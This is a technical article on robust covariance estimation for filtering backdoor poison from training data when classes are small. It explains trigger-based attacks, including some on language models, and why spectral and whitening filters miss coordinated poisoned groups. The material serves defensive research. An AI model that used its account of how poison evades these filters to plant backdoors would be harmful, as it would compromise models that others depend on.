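# Robust covariance estimation for poison filtering when classes have few examples

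## Why poison filters whiten the features of a class

Poison filters search a training set for examples that an attacker has planted and delete them before the final model is trained. Many compare a neural network's internal representations of the examples that share a label, and flag a small group that sits apart from the rest. Whether a distance in some direction is suspicious depends on how much the clean examples vary in that direction, so some filters first estimate this variation as a covariance matrix and rescale the data by it. Robust covariance estimation provides such estimates when part of the data is corrupt. Its guarantees require large samples, but a class may have only a few hundred examples, each represented by thousands of numbers.

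### Backdoors and the poisoned class

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a trained model give an answer chosen by the attacker whenever the input carries a particular mark, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on other inputs. The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first such attack to 2017, when Gu and colleagues stamped a small patch on some training images and changed the labels of those images to a target class, so the network learned to associate the patch with that class. This kind of attacker never touches the training run and only has to add examples to data that someone else will use.

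A false label puts the poisoned examples in the target class. In a common test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the attacker takes pictures of trucks, sets one pixel to a fixed colour and labels them "deer". The deer class then holds 5,000 real deer and some marked trucks. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that with 125 marked trucks in the class, the trained network classified 63% of marked test images as deer. With 250, the figure was 89%, and accuracy on ordinary images was still 92%. An attacker can also avoid false labels by altering images that already belong to the target class, so that their labels stay plausible to a human reader. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this clean-label poison in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*.

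The poisoned group can be a very small part of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that the number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor hardly grew with the size of the dataset.

Proofs about filters must specify what the attacker can do. *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (Dong, Hopkins and Li, 2019) adopts the usual model, in which n examples come independently from the clean distribution and an adversary then inspects all of them and replaces a share ε with arbitrary points. An older model, due to the statistician Peter Huber, allows only additions. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) explains that replacement is harsher because the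 adversary sees the sample before choosing a strategy and can delete good points as well as add bad ones. An attacker who labels marked trucks as "deer" only adds points to that class, so a guarantee against replacement also covers this attack.

The poison fraction ε here means the poisoned share of all n examples in the class. Published figures often use another denominator. Hayase and colleagues divide by the number of clean examples, so their 5% (250 trucks against 5,000 deer) is an ε of 4.8%. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) gives the rate as a share of the whole training set, which can differ from ε far more. Ten percent of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images, and moving them all into one class of 5,000 makes ε one half.

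### Feature vectors, covariance and a running example

Filters rarely operate on raw pixels, because the variation in pixels hides the trigger. They instead use feature vectors. An example's feature vector is the list of d numbers that a hidden layer of the trained network outputs for it. Training tends to amplify the trigger's effect on these numbers, because the trigger predicts the label so well.

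The mean of a class is the list of its d feature averages. The variance of a feature is its average squared deviation from the mean. The covariance of two features is the average product of their deviations, which is positive when the features tend to rise and fall together. The covariance matrix is the d-by-d table of these variances and covariances. The clean covariance, Σ, is the covariance matrix of the unpoisoned examples alone.

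The covariance matrix Σ also gives the variance along any direction in feature space. For a direction u of length one, the variance is uᵀΣu. The eigenvectors of Σ, or principal directions, are the directions v that the matrix scales without turning, so that Σv = λv. The eigenvalue λ is the variance of the data along v. There are d principal directions, all at right angles to one another, and the top direction is the one with the largest variance.

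Class sizes and feature counts vary a good deal. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training examples per class, and Hayase and colleagues used 4,096 features for each example. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes with 500 training examples each. ImageNet, the standard large photo dataset, has about 1,300 per class, and ResNet-50, a common network for it, produces 2,048 features in its last hidden layer.

The calculations from here on use one invented class with n = 500 examples, of which 25 are poisoned (ε = 5%), and d = 2,048 features. Along the jth principal direction, the clean examples have variance 100/j, which is 100 for the top direction, 1 for the hundredth, and about 0.05 for the last. The mean of the poisoned examples is 6 units away from the clean mean along the hundredth direction. Since the clean standard deviation there is 1, the poison shift is Δ = 6 clean standard deviations. For simplicity, the clean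 and poisoned examples both follow normal distributions with the same covariance.

The two groups hardly overlap on the hundredth direction alone. A threshold at 3, halfway between the means, would flag fewer than one of the 475 clean examples on average and would almost never miss a poisoned one. The hard part is finding that direction among 2,048 without knowing which examples are poisoned.

### The top-direction filter and what it misses

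Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a filter that subtracts the class mean from every feature vector, computes the top direction v of the whole class, including the poison, and scores each example by the square of its coordinate along v. The filter deletes the highest-scoring examples, one and a half times as many as the assumed number of poisoned ones. They then train a new network on the remaining examples.

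The reason this can work lies in the covariance of a mixture. Write δ for the difference between the poisoned and the clean mean in the original units, and Σₚ for the covariance of the poisoned group. The covariance of the whole class is then

(1 − ε)Σ + εΣₚ + ε(1 − ε)δδᵀ.

The last term is extra variance along the line joining the two means. If this variance is large enough, that line becomes the top direction, or close to it. Tran and colleagues prove that the filter separates the groups, up to an error of ε in each, when the squared distance between the means is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper bound on the variance of either group in any direction.

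In the eight attacks in their main CIFAR-10 results that used 250 poisoned images, the filter left between 0 and 57 of those images in place. After retraining, the attack's success rate was within one percentage point of its rate on a network trained without poison. The method is still widely used. Tamang chose the 2018 version as a standard reference defence, and Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, describe it as a common benchmark for models of program code, though they found its usual settings suboptimal in two thirds of their attack scenarios.

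The filter fails against some other triggers. When Hayase and colleagues applied it to the class with 250 marked trucks, the trigger still worked on the retrained network 88% of the time, compared with 89% without the filter. They attribute such failures to clean data with a large condition number κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance over all directions. In their experiments, the poison often separated from the clean data along directions where the clean data varied little, and the top direction pointed elsewhere.

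The running example is built to have this problem, with κ = 2,048. The poison adds ε(1 − ε) × 36 = 1.71 to the variance along the hundredth direction, raising it from 1 to 2.71. This moves the direction from hundredth place to thirty-seventh, but the top direction still has a variance of 100, all of it due to ordinary differences among clean examples. The poisoned examples look like any others along the top direction, so the filter would delete 37 or 38 examples and catch about two of the 25 poisoned ones, no better than a random draw. With σ² = 100, the theorem's condition requires a squared distance of 12,000, but the actual squared distance is 36.

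A filter of this kind also needs the poison to be a minority of the class. The class mean lies a fraction ε of the way from the clean mean to the poisoned mean, so in the running example it is 0.3 units from the clean group and 5.7 from the poisoned group. At ε = ½ the two groups are equally far from the class mean, and squared scores cannot separate them. This is a likely cause of a collapse in performance that Tamang reports as unexplained. With half the target class poisoned, the ranking scored 0.545, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

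### Whitening by the clean covariance

Whitening puts all directions on the same footing. It subtracts the clean mean μ from a feature vector x and multiplies the result by the inverse square root of the covariance:

z = Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ).

Whitening divides the coordinate of x − μ along each principal direction by the clean standard deviation in that direction. In the running example, coordinates along the top direction shrink by a factor of 10, those along the hundredth stay the same, and those along the last grow by a factor of about 4.5. Clean data then have variance one in every direction.

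The length of z is the Mahalanobis distance of x from the clean mean, √((x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)). It measures how unusual a displacement is, given how the clean data vary. In the running example, a displacement of six units along the top direction is a Mahalanobis distance of 0.6, well within the ordinary spread, while the same displacement along the hundredth direction is a distance of 6. The poison shift Δ is the Mahalanobis distance between the poisoned mean and the clean mean.

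Whitening is also a natural way to measure the attacker's trigger. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) exactly solves a small model of a backdoored classifier, a single artificial neuron trained on two normally distributed classes. Once the neuron has adapted to the poison, the attack's success depends on the trigger only through its Mahalanobis length and its angle to the difference between the classes. A trigger of a given size therefore counts most in directions where clean inputs vary least. The result concerns inputs, not hidden features, but it suggests why an effective trigger might end up in the directions that an unwhitened filter ranks low.

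After whitening by the true Σ, the poisoned direction of the running example has variance 2.71 and all others have variance 1, so the poisoned direction now has the largest variance. The theorem of Tran and colleagues still does not apply, because with σ² = 1 it requires a squared distance of 120 and the example has 36. But that condition is sufficient, not necessary, and they did not try to tighten the constants. A more serious problem is that these variances assume an unlimited sample. With 500 examples, chance fluctuations across 2,048 directions are larger than the poisoned direction's excess variance of 1.71, which limits the top-direction score even when Σ is known exactly.

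The defender does not know Σ, the covariance of the clean examples, and has to estimate it from a class that also contains poisoned ones. Whitening by the exact covariance of the whole class gives every direction variance one, so the poisoned direction no longer stands out. The defender therefore needs a robust estimator, one whose error stays bounded when an ε share of the examples is replaced by arbitrary points.

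### Three ways to score an example

To filter a class, the defender trains a network on the suspect data, extracts the class's feature vectors, estimates the clean mean and covariance with a robust estimator, and whitens every example in the class. The defender then gives each example an outlier score, removes those with the highest scores, usually 1.5εn of them, and retrains from scratch. SPECTRE, the defence of Hayase and colleagues, follows these steps but projects the features to fewer dimensions before estimating the mean and covariance. Removing 1.5εn examples requires assuming a value for ε. Le and colleagues consider this unrealistic in practice, so they remove a fixed percentage instead.

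The simplest score is the squared length of the whitened vector, |z|², which is the squared Mahalanobis distance. It weights every direction equally, which is a weakness in high dimension. In the running example, the squared length of a clean example averages about 2,048, with a standard deviation of 64. Poison adds 36 on average, roughly half a standard deviation, so the two groups largely overlap.

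Applied to whitened data, the rule of Tran and colleagues scores each example by its squared component along the top direction, (v·z)². If v is the poisoned direction, clean examples score about 1 on average and poisoned ones about 37. But an attacker can use several triggers, each shifting its own group of examples along a different direction, and a score based on one direction may miss the other groups.

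Dong and colleagues devised the quantum entropy score to cover both situations. It is a weighted average of the squared coordinates of z, with more weight on directions where the whitened class has more variance. The name comes from the optimization problem behind the weights, which rewards high variance and also, through an entropy term borrowed from quantum physics, spread over many directions. In the version that Hayase and colleagues use, C is the average of zzᵀ over the class, ‖C‖ is its largest eigenvalue, I is the identity matrix, and the score is

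zᵀQz / tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(C − I) / (‖C‖ − 1)).

Here tr(Q) is the sum of the eigenvalues of Q, and exp is the matrix exponential, which keeps the principal directions of a matrix and replaces each eigenvalue by its exponential. The top direction has weight e^α, and any direction with variance one has weight 1. At α = 0 all weights are equal, and the score is the squared length divided by the number of dimensions. As α grows without limit, the score approaches the squared component along the top direction. With α = 4 and an unlimited sample, the poisoned direction of the running example would have about 55 times the weight of any other. This would put the score of a typical poisoned example about twenty standard deviations above the clean average.

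Hayase and colleagues compared values of α on three CIFAR-10 attacks that divide the poisoned images among one, two or three triggers. The table gives the number of poisoned images left in the class after the filter removed its quota.

| Triggers | Poisoned images | α = 0 (squared length) | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 8 | α = ∞ (top direction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 118 |
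| 2 | 250 | 69 | 40 | 30 | 49 | 97 |
| 3 | 62 | 22 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Filtering by the top direction works worst against the largest group of poisoned images, which Hayase and colleagues attribute to a strong signature that occupies several directions. Filtering by squared length works worst against the smallest group, whose signature is weak and occupies few directions. They kept α = 4 for all their other experiments and report that the results depend little on the exact value.

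## What goes wrong when the ordinary sample covariance is used

The ordinary estimate of a class's covariance is the sample covariance,

S = [(x₁ − x̄)(x₁ − x̄)ᵀ + … + (xₙ − x̄)(xₙ − x̄)ᵀ] / (n − 1),

where x̄ is the mean of the n feature vectors. Poisoned examples count in S as much as clean ones. The matrix also has about d²/2 distinct entries, which for 2,048 features comes to 2.1 million numbers that the defender must estimate from 500 examples. This shortage of examples does damage even when nobody has poisoned the class, so the clean case comes first.

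### Distorted variances when examples outnumber features

Suppose that all n examples are clean and follow a normal distribution. After whitening by the true Σ, the sample covariance becomes Σ^(−1/2) S Σ^(−1/2). The eigenvalues of this matrix are ratios of estimated to true variance, and a perfect estimate would make them all equal to one. The Marchenko–Pastur law, which dates from 1967, describes how far they spread out instead. When n and d are both large, they fill the interval from

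(1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))².

For 50 dimensions and 500 examples, √(d/n) is 0.316 and the interval runs from 0.47 to 1.73. S therefore underestimates the true variance by more than half in one direction and overestimates it by 73% in another. In *Mathematics of Data Science*, Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) plot the eigenvalues for 1,000 samples of pure noise in 500 dimensions, where the interval runs from 0.09 to 2.9. They warn that someone looking at such a plot could believe the data had a low-dimensional structure, although the true variance is the same in every direction.

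More examples narrow the interval slowly. The relative spectral error is 2√(d/n) + d/n, so halving it takes roughly four times as many examples. This is consistent with the general √(d/n) rule, which *Precise sample covariance spectral norm error* (Stojnic, 2026) traces through the earlier literature. An error of 10% requires about 420 examples per dimension, or 21,000 examples for 50 dimensions. For a fixed error, the number of examples required grows in proportion to d rather than d².

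Whitening makes matters worse because it uses the inverse of the covariance, and the inverse of an estimate that is right on average is not itself right on average. If the true variance is 1 and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the reciprocals are 2 and 0.67, which average 1.33 instead of 1. *Fundamental Limits of Stability Inference in High-Dimensional Complex Systems* (2026) gives the general rule that an underestimate of the variance raises the reciprocal by more than an equal overestimate lowers it. For covariance matrices estimated from normal data, the average of S⁻¹ is exactly Σ⁻¹ multiplied by (n − 1)/(n − d − 2). *Why your model parameter confidences might be too optimistic* (Hartlap, Simon and Schneider, 2006) brought this result to the attention of astronomers.

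The table shows the size of both effects for 500 clean examples. The last column is the upper end of the Marchenko–Pastur interval divided by the lower end. This ratio shows how unevenly whitening by S weights directions that should have equal weight.

| Dimensions | Estimated variance as a multiple of the true one | Average inflation of the inverse | Largest weight divided by smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
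| 10 | 0.74 to 1.30 | 1.02 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 0.47 to 1.73 | 1.11 | 3.7 |
| 125 | 0.25 to 2.25 | 1.34 | 9 |
| 250 | 0.09 to 2.91 | 2.01 | 34 |
| 400 | 0.01 to 3.59 | 5.09 | 322 |

At 490 dimensions the average inflation is 62, and at 498 the average no longer exists. If the inflation were the same in all directions, it would not change the ranking of the examples, and the defender could divide it out. The uneven weights are harder to correct because the defender does not know which directions S has underestimated.

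The inflation also does not appear in the scores of the examples used to compute S. Their squared Mahalanobis distances always average (n − 1)d/n, which is 249.5 at 250 dimensions, while new clean examples from the same distribution would average about 504. Any procedure that estimates the covariance from some examples and scores others has to allow for this gap, or it will flag clean examples merely because they were left out of the estimate.

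### Equal distances when features outnumber examples

The deviations xᵢ − x̄ add up to zero, so n of them span at most n − 1 dimensions. In the running example they span 499 of the 2,048. The estimated variance is exactly zero in the remaining 1,549 directions, so S has zero eigenvalues and no inverse.

A common workaround is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the non-zero eigenvalues and leaves the others at zero. This computes Mahalanobis distances within the 499-dimensional space that the data span. Hartlap and colleagues tested it on simulated data with 60 observations of up to 240 variables. When there were fewer variables than observations, the known factor corrected the inverse. Beyond that point, the bias depended on the true covariance, which is unknown, and they advise strongly against the method. Shrinkage is another way to obtain an invertible matrix, and *Optimal Recovery of Precision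 Matrix for Mahalanobis Distance* (2019) recommends it for noisy, high-dimensional data.

The pseudo-inverse has a more basic defect for a poison filter. Pires and Branco (2019), in *High dimensionality*, prove that when d is at least n − 1, every example has the same Mahalanobis distance from the class mean. The proof assumes only that the points are in general position, meaning that their deviations from that mean span n − 1 dimensions, as they almost surely do when the features vary continuously.

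The argument runs through leverage, a quantity from linear regression. Take any list of n responses, one per example, and fit it by least squares to the d features and a constant. The fitted values are H times the responses, where H is an n-by-n matrix that depends only on the features. The leverage hᵢᵢ of example i is the ith diagonal entry of H, the weight of the example's own response in its fitted value. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) proves that

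hᵢᵢ = 1/n + Dᵢ²/(n − 1),

where Dᵢ is the Mahalanobis distance of example i from the class mean under S. Leverage and distance therefore rank the examples identically.

A regression with d ≥ n − 1 features and a constant has at least as many coefficients as there are responses, so it can reproduce any responses exactly. Each fitted value then equals the example's own response. H is the identity matrix and every leverage is 1. Solving for the distance gives

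Dᵢ² = (n − 1)(1 − 1/n) = (n − 1)²/n.

In the running example, this score is 498 for all 500 examples. The poison shift does not appear in the formula, so poison at 6 clean standard deviations and poison at 6,000 both score 498. Pires and Branco show that the squared distance between any two examples is also fixed, at 2(n − 1), or 998 here, so these distances don't help either. After whitening, three points form an equilateral triangle, four form a regular tetrahedron, and 500 form the 499-dimensional equivalent, whatever the data looked like before.

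The collapse begins well before d reaches n. The value (n − 1)²/n is also the upper limit on the squared distance in any dimension, because a leverage cannot exceed 1. For n = 500, the limit is 498. At 50 dimensions the average squared distance is 50, so an outlier can score up to about 10 times the average. At 400 dimensions the average is 399, and no example can score more than 1.25 times the average.

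Searching for a direction that reveals the poison also fails. Pires and Branco prove that when d ≥ n − 1, some projection of the data reproduces any chosen arrangement of the n points in the plane, up to stretching and shifting. The same holds on a line, so for any 25 of the 500 examples there is a direction along which those 25 share one value and the other 475 share another. Such a direction exists for 25 examples drawn at random as well as for the poisoned ones, so finding one is not evidence of poison.

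### How a poisoned group masks itself

Projecting to 50 dimensions would avoid the collapse, but S would still be computed from data that includes the poisoned examples. As a group, these pull the class mean towards themselves and add variance along their own direction. Both changes make them look less unusual, which statisticians call masking. Leverage puts an upper limit on how unusual the group can look.

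Suppose that m poisoned examples have identical feature vectors, an extreme case of a trigger that dominates the hidden layer. Dalhousie University's *Leverage*, a set of lecture notes, derives the limit in three steps:

1. Applying H twice has the same effect as applying it once, because a second regression leaves the fitted values unchanged. With the symmetry of H, this means that hᵢᵢ equals the sum of the squares of all entries in row i.
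2. If i is one of the m identical examples, m of the entries in its row are equal to hᵢᵢ, so hᵢᵢ ≥ m·hᵢᵢ².
3. Dividing by m·hᵢᵢ gives hᵢᵢ ≤ 1/m.

Inserting this into the formula for the distance gives

Dᵢ² ≤ (n − 1)(1/m − 1/n).

With m = 25 identical poisoned examples in a class of n = 500, each poisoned example's score is limited to about 19, however far away the attacker puts the group. The class average in 50 dimensions is about 50, so a filter that deletes the highest scores would delete clean data instead. At this class size and dimension, any group of ten or more identical examples scores below the class average. A single outlier can score as high as 498, so the sample covariance works tolerably for isolated errors but badly for a coordinated group.

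Real poisoned examples are not identical, but the same limit applies to their mean. For any m examples, the squared Mahalanobis distance of their mean from the class mean is at most (n − 1)(1/m − 1/n). Scatter within the group adds to the individual scores, so the poison no longer scores below the average.

The running example has scatter of this kind. This calculation keeps 50 principal directions, including the hundredth, and ignores sampling error for now. Under the clean covariance, the squared distance between the poisoned and clean means is 36. Under the covariance of the whole class, the variance along the hundredth direction is 2.71 and the poisoned mean is 5.7 units from the class mean, so the squared distance is 5.7²/2.71, or 12. The average gap in squared length between poisoned and clean examples therefore shrinks from 36 to 12, while clean scores have a standard deviation of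 about 10. A random poisoned example scores higher than a random clean one about 98% of the time under the clean covariance and about 79% of the time under the contaminated one.

*Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) shows masking in a set of 59 Italian wines with 13 chemical measurements each. Distances based on the sample covariance flag none of the wines, but seven stand out clearly when the distances are based on a robust estimate.

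Irrelevant dimensions make squared length worse at detecting outliers, even without masking. In *ICS for Multivariate Outlier Detection with Application to Quality Control*, Archimbaud, Nordhausen and Ruiz-Gazen (2016) studied a small shifted cluster like the one in the running example. They prove that as irrelevant dimensions are added, the cluster's average score lead over clean points stays fixed, while the standard deviation of the difference between two scores grows like 2√d. This holds for both the contaminated covariance and the exact clean one. Their result implies that the chance of an outlier scoring higher than a clean point approaches one half, although they describe it as becoming small. In the running example, this chance is about 65% with all 2,048 features and the true Σ.

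### No top direction after whitening

The top-direction score avoids this dilution, but whitening by the class's own covariance leaves it nothing to find. If S is invertible, the covariance of the whitened class is

S^(−1/2) S S^(−1/2) = I.

All directions tie for the top direction of the identity matrix, so the one a program returns depends on rounding errors. With the pseudo-inverse, the 499 directions that the data span tie in the same way.

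The quantum entropy score also needs differences in variance. Because C in its formula is now (1 − 1/n)I, the score weights all directions equally and reduces to squared length divided by d, which is subject to the masking described above. Estimating S on one half of the class and scoring the other half breaks the exact tie but does not restore the signal. Both halves contain about the same share of poison, so the poison's excess variance still cancels on average and the top direction is random.

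### Scarcity and contamination need separate treatment

Too few examples and too much poison are separate problems, and fixing one does not fix the other. With 50,000 examples in 50 dimensions, the Marchenko–Pastur interval narrows to between 0.94 and 1.06, and the sample covariance accurately estimates the covariance of the whole class. But if 5% of the class is poisoned, the upper limit on the squared distance of the poisoned mean is still 19. For large n, this limit is (1 − ε)/ε, which depends only on the poison fraction ε. The defender needs an estimate of the clean covariance, which more data from the same mixture does not provide. *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase et al., 2022) likewise uses a robust covariance estimate in its guarantee for a poison filter.

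Removing the poison's influence does not fix the shortage of examples either. If an oracle deleted exactly the 25 poisoned examples from the running example, the remaining 475 would span only 474 of the 2,048 dimensions, so their covariance would still be singular. Practical robust estimators need more data than that. The minimum covariance determinant estimator, which Hubert and colleagues used on the wines, searches for the subset of at least half the examples whose sample covariance has the smallest determinant. The subset must contain more than d examples, so n must exceed 2d, and Hubert and colleagues recommend more than 5d. For 2,048 features, this means at least 4,097 examples and preferably more than 10,240. With 500 examples, d would have to be below 100 to meet the recommendation.

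Robust methods that can run on scarce data can still flag clean examples as poison. Pires and Branco simulated groups of 40 clean, normally distributed examples with 2,000 variables, modelled on gene measurements from colon tissue, and applied five outlier detectors. Each detector should have flagged one example per group on average. ROBPCA, a widely used robust form of principal component analysis, flagged a median of 12. With only five of the variables, the median fell to 2.

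## The standard robust estimator and the source of its quadratic requirement

Whitening a class by its own covariance gives every direction variance one, so the variances no longer reveal the poison, but the fourth powers of the whitened coordinates still can. In *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016) built a filter that uses these fourth powers. It was among the first fast covariance estimators whose error does not grow with the dimension, and SPECTRE uses a later version of it.

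### Checking a covariance with degree-two polynomials

The filter assumes that the clean examples follow a normal distribution with mean zero. A defender who does not know the mean can pair the examples at random and divide the difference within each pair by √2. These differences have mean zero and the same covariance Σ. Pairing halves the sample and can double the poison fraction, as Ozminkowski, Jiang and Neykov (2026) point out in *Statistical Guarantees for Covariance Estimation with Adversarial Corruption under Constraints*. In the running example, pairing leaves 250 differences, and up to 25 of them (10%) involve a poisoned example.

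Let Σ′ be the average of xxᵀ over the whole class, poison included, and let y = Σ′^(−1/2)x be an example whitened by it. The filter works with polynomials of the form

p(x) = yᵀMy − tr(M),

where M is any symmetric d-by-d matrix whose squared entries add up to one half. One such polynomial is (y₁² − 1)/√2, which measures the variance of the first whitened coordinate. Another is y₁y₂, which measures the covariance of the first two. If the data really were normal with covariance Σ′, each polynomial would have mean zero and mean square one.

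*Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) treats robust covariance estimation as equivalent to robustly estimating the mean of every normalised degree-two polynomial. These polynomials cover every way a covariance estimate can be wrong. Their mean squares are more informative than their means over the class, which whitening by Σ′ makes exactly zero. For a share ε of the examples to contribute s to the mean of a polynomial, it must contribute at least s²/ε to the mean square. With ε = 5%, contributing 0.3 to the mean adds at least 1.8 to the mean square, which would total about 1 for clean data.

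### The filter step by step

Each pass of the filter has four steps:

1. Compute Σ′ from the remaining examples and whiten them. Delete any example whose squared whitened length exceeds a large constant times d log n, which clean normal examples almost never reach.
2. Find the polynomial p\* with the largest mean square. To do this, write each matrix yyᵀ as a list of d² numbers, average the products of all pairs of these numbers, subtract the contribution of the identity matrix, and take the top eigenvector of the result.
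3. If the mean square of p\* is at most 1 + Cε log²(1/ε), where C is a constant, stop and return Σ′ as the estimate.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each example's value of p\* lies from the median value. Find a cut-off T that at least three times as many examples exceed as clean data would allow, delete those examples, and start again.

In step 4, the allowance for clean data is a share ε/(T² log² T) of the class. The filter deletes at least three times that share, so at least about two thirds of the deleted examples are poisoned. Over all passes, the filter therefore deletes at most about half as many clean examples as there are poisoned ones.

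The stopping rule also determines the accuracy. When the filter stops, the remaining poison can contribute only about ε log²(1/ε) to the mean square of any polynomial. It can therefore contribute at most the square root of the product of ε and that amount to the polynomial's mean. This is ε log(1/ε) up to a constant, which is the error the theorem guarantees.

### One pass in one dimension

Take 475 clean examples from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and put 25 poisoned examples at the value 4. The average of x² over the class is

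0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 16 = 1.75,

so the pooled estimate of the variance is 75% too high. In one dimension there is only one polynomial to check, apart from its sign:

p(x) = (x²/1.75 − 1)/√2.

Its value on each poisoned example is 5.76. The mean square over the clean examples is about 0.42, and over the whole class it is

0.95 × 0.42 + 0.05 × 5.76² ≈ 2.06.

Normal data with variance 1.75 would give about 1, so the filter continues to step 4. A cut at p = 3 deletes all 25 poisoned examples and, on average, one clean example. On the next pass, the variance estimate is 0.98 and the mean square is 0.92, so the filter stops.

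This calculation uses a more convenient cut-off than the proof does. The 2016 algorithm allows only cut-offs of at least 10 ln(1/ε), which is 30 at ε = 5%. The poisoned examples score 5.76, so the filter would leave them in place. It would still miss them if they were further out, because they would also inflate Σ′. However far away the attacker puts 25 identical examples, p never exceeds 13.4. At ε = 1% the corresponding limit is 70 and the smallest cut-off is 46, so the filter could delete a sufficiently distant group. The proof covers only sufficiently small ε, and its constants are not optimized.

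In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), the same six researchers, including Diakonikolas and Kamath, report that a naive implementation had this problem in their experiments and often removed no outliers. They replaced the fixed cut-off with a search for a cut-off that deletes between ε/2 and 3ε/2 of the examples. In the one-dimensional example, that range is 13 to 37 examples, and the cut at p = 3 deletes 26, which is within it.

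### What the theorem guarantees

The 2017 version of the theorem applies when the clean examples are normal with covariance Σ and an adversary has replaced a sufficiently small share ε of them. If the sample size n is at least a constant times d²/ε², multiplied by powers of log(d/ε), then with probability at least 9/10 the filter returns an estimate Σ̂ with

‖Σ^(−1/2) Σ̂ Σ^(−1/2) − I‖_F = O(ε log(1/ε)).

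The left-hand side is the relative Frobenius error, and the constant in O(·) does not depend on the dimension. At ε = 5%, ε log(1/ε) is 0.15.

More examples do not reduce this error to zero. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) explains why for the analogous problem of estimating a mean. If two normal distributions differ by only about ε, an adversary can add different poison to each so that the two mixtures are identical. It is then impossible to tell which distribution was the clean one from a sample of any size. For covariances, this leaves an unavoidable error of order ε, so the theorem is within a factor of log(1/ε) of the best possible.

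The first version of the 2016 proof needed about d³/ε² examples because it required the clean examples to have very thin tails along every polynomial at once, which only a large sample ensures. The improved proof uses a weaker condition. If poison raises the mean square of a polynomial by more than ε, then for some T, poisoned examples on which the polynomial exceeds T make up roughly ε/T² of the sample. Clean examples with values above T only have to be rarer than that, which holds with about d²/ε² examples.

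The test in step 3 needs clean features to be normal, because normality determines what the mean square should be. If a clean feature instead had a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, its average fourth power would be six times its squared variance, compared with three times for a normal feature. The mean square of p would then be 2.5, higher than in the poisoned example above, and the filter would start deleting clean examples.

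In *Nearly Optimal Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation Beyond Gaussians* (2025), Novikov relaxes this assumption. His estimator handles elliptical distributions, which have the same ellipsoidal contours as a normal distribution but can have much heavier tails. It still needs a quadratic number of samples, about d² log⁵(d)/ε². Ozminkowski and colleagues add that the Frobenius bound requires ε to exceed a constant times log(d)/√d. For 2,048 features, log(d)/√d is 0.17, so the running example has too little poison for the bound to apply unless the constant is below about 0.3.

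### Why Frobenius accuracy takes d² examples

The d² in the theorem has two sources. One is unrelated to poison, since estimating the covariance with small relative Frobenius error requires about d² examples even on clean data.

Suppose the defender whitens n clean examples by the true Σ and computes their covariance. The result should be the identity matrix, but each off-diagonal entry has a sampling variance of 1/n and each diagonal entry a variance of 2/n. The squared errors sum to d(d + 1)/n on average, so the relative Frobenius error is about d/√n. Cheng, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2019) state in *Faster Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Covariance Estimation* that no estimator can beat the corresponding rate in the original units by more than a constant factor. Any method needs about d²/ε² examples to reduce the error to ε.

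Relative spectral error is much smaller than relative Frobenius error because it measures only the error in the worst direction instead of adding up errors over the whole matrix. With 500 clean examples in 50 dimensions, the relative spectral error is 0.73 and the relative Frobenius error is about 2.3. Reducing the error to 0.1 requires 21,000 examples for the spectral norm and 255,000 for the Frobenius norm.

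Theorists prefer the Frobenius measure because it determines how well the estimated distribution matches the true one. Li and Ye (2020) state in *Robust Gaussian Covariance Estimation in Nearly-Matrix Multiplication Time* that, for small errors and up to constant factors, relative Frobenius error equals the total variation distance between the two normal distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event.

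A poison filter only needs whitening to bring the variance of the clean data close to one in every direction; it does not need to match the whole distribution. A covariance estimate with small relative spectral error is enough, and getting one from clean data takes a number of examples proportional to d.

### Why the filter needs d² examples even for spectral accuracy

The filter cannot benefit from this lower requirement because it detects poison through fourth powers. Their averages are unreliable until n is of order d², even if the defender only wants spectral accuracy.

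Even one clean example can make the mean square large. In d dimensions, its squared length after whitening is about d. If the direction u points at this example, the polynomial ((u·y)² − 1)/√2 has a value of about d/√2 there, so the example alone adds about d²/(2n) to the mean square. With 500 examples in 50 dimensions, it adds 2.4 and raises the mean square above 3, which is higher than the 25 poisoned examples raised it in the one-dimensional case. The contribution is small for every clean example only when n is well above d².

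Once d reaches n − 1, every group of examples has a direction that separates it from the rest. Degree-two polynomials can do this in far fewer dimensions, because they have d(d + 1)/2 adjustable coefficients instead of d. In 32 dimensions they have 528, so for any 25 of 500 examples in general position, some polynomial takes one value on those 25 and another on the remaining 475, whether or not the 25 are poisoned.

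The quadratic requirement comes from two of the conditions that Diakonikolas and colleagues (2016) place on the clean sample. The sample covariance must have a relative Frobenius error of order ε, and the mean square of every degree-two polynomial must be within a factor of 1 + O(ε) of its value under the normal distribution. Each condition requires about d²/ε² examples. Their proof that a random sample meets all the conditions uses d² log⁵(d/(ετ))/ε² examples, where τ is the permitted probability of failure.

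### A linear number of examples at exponential cost

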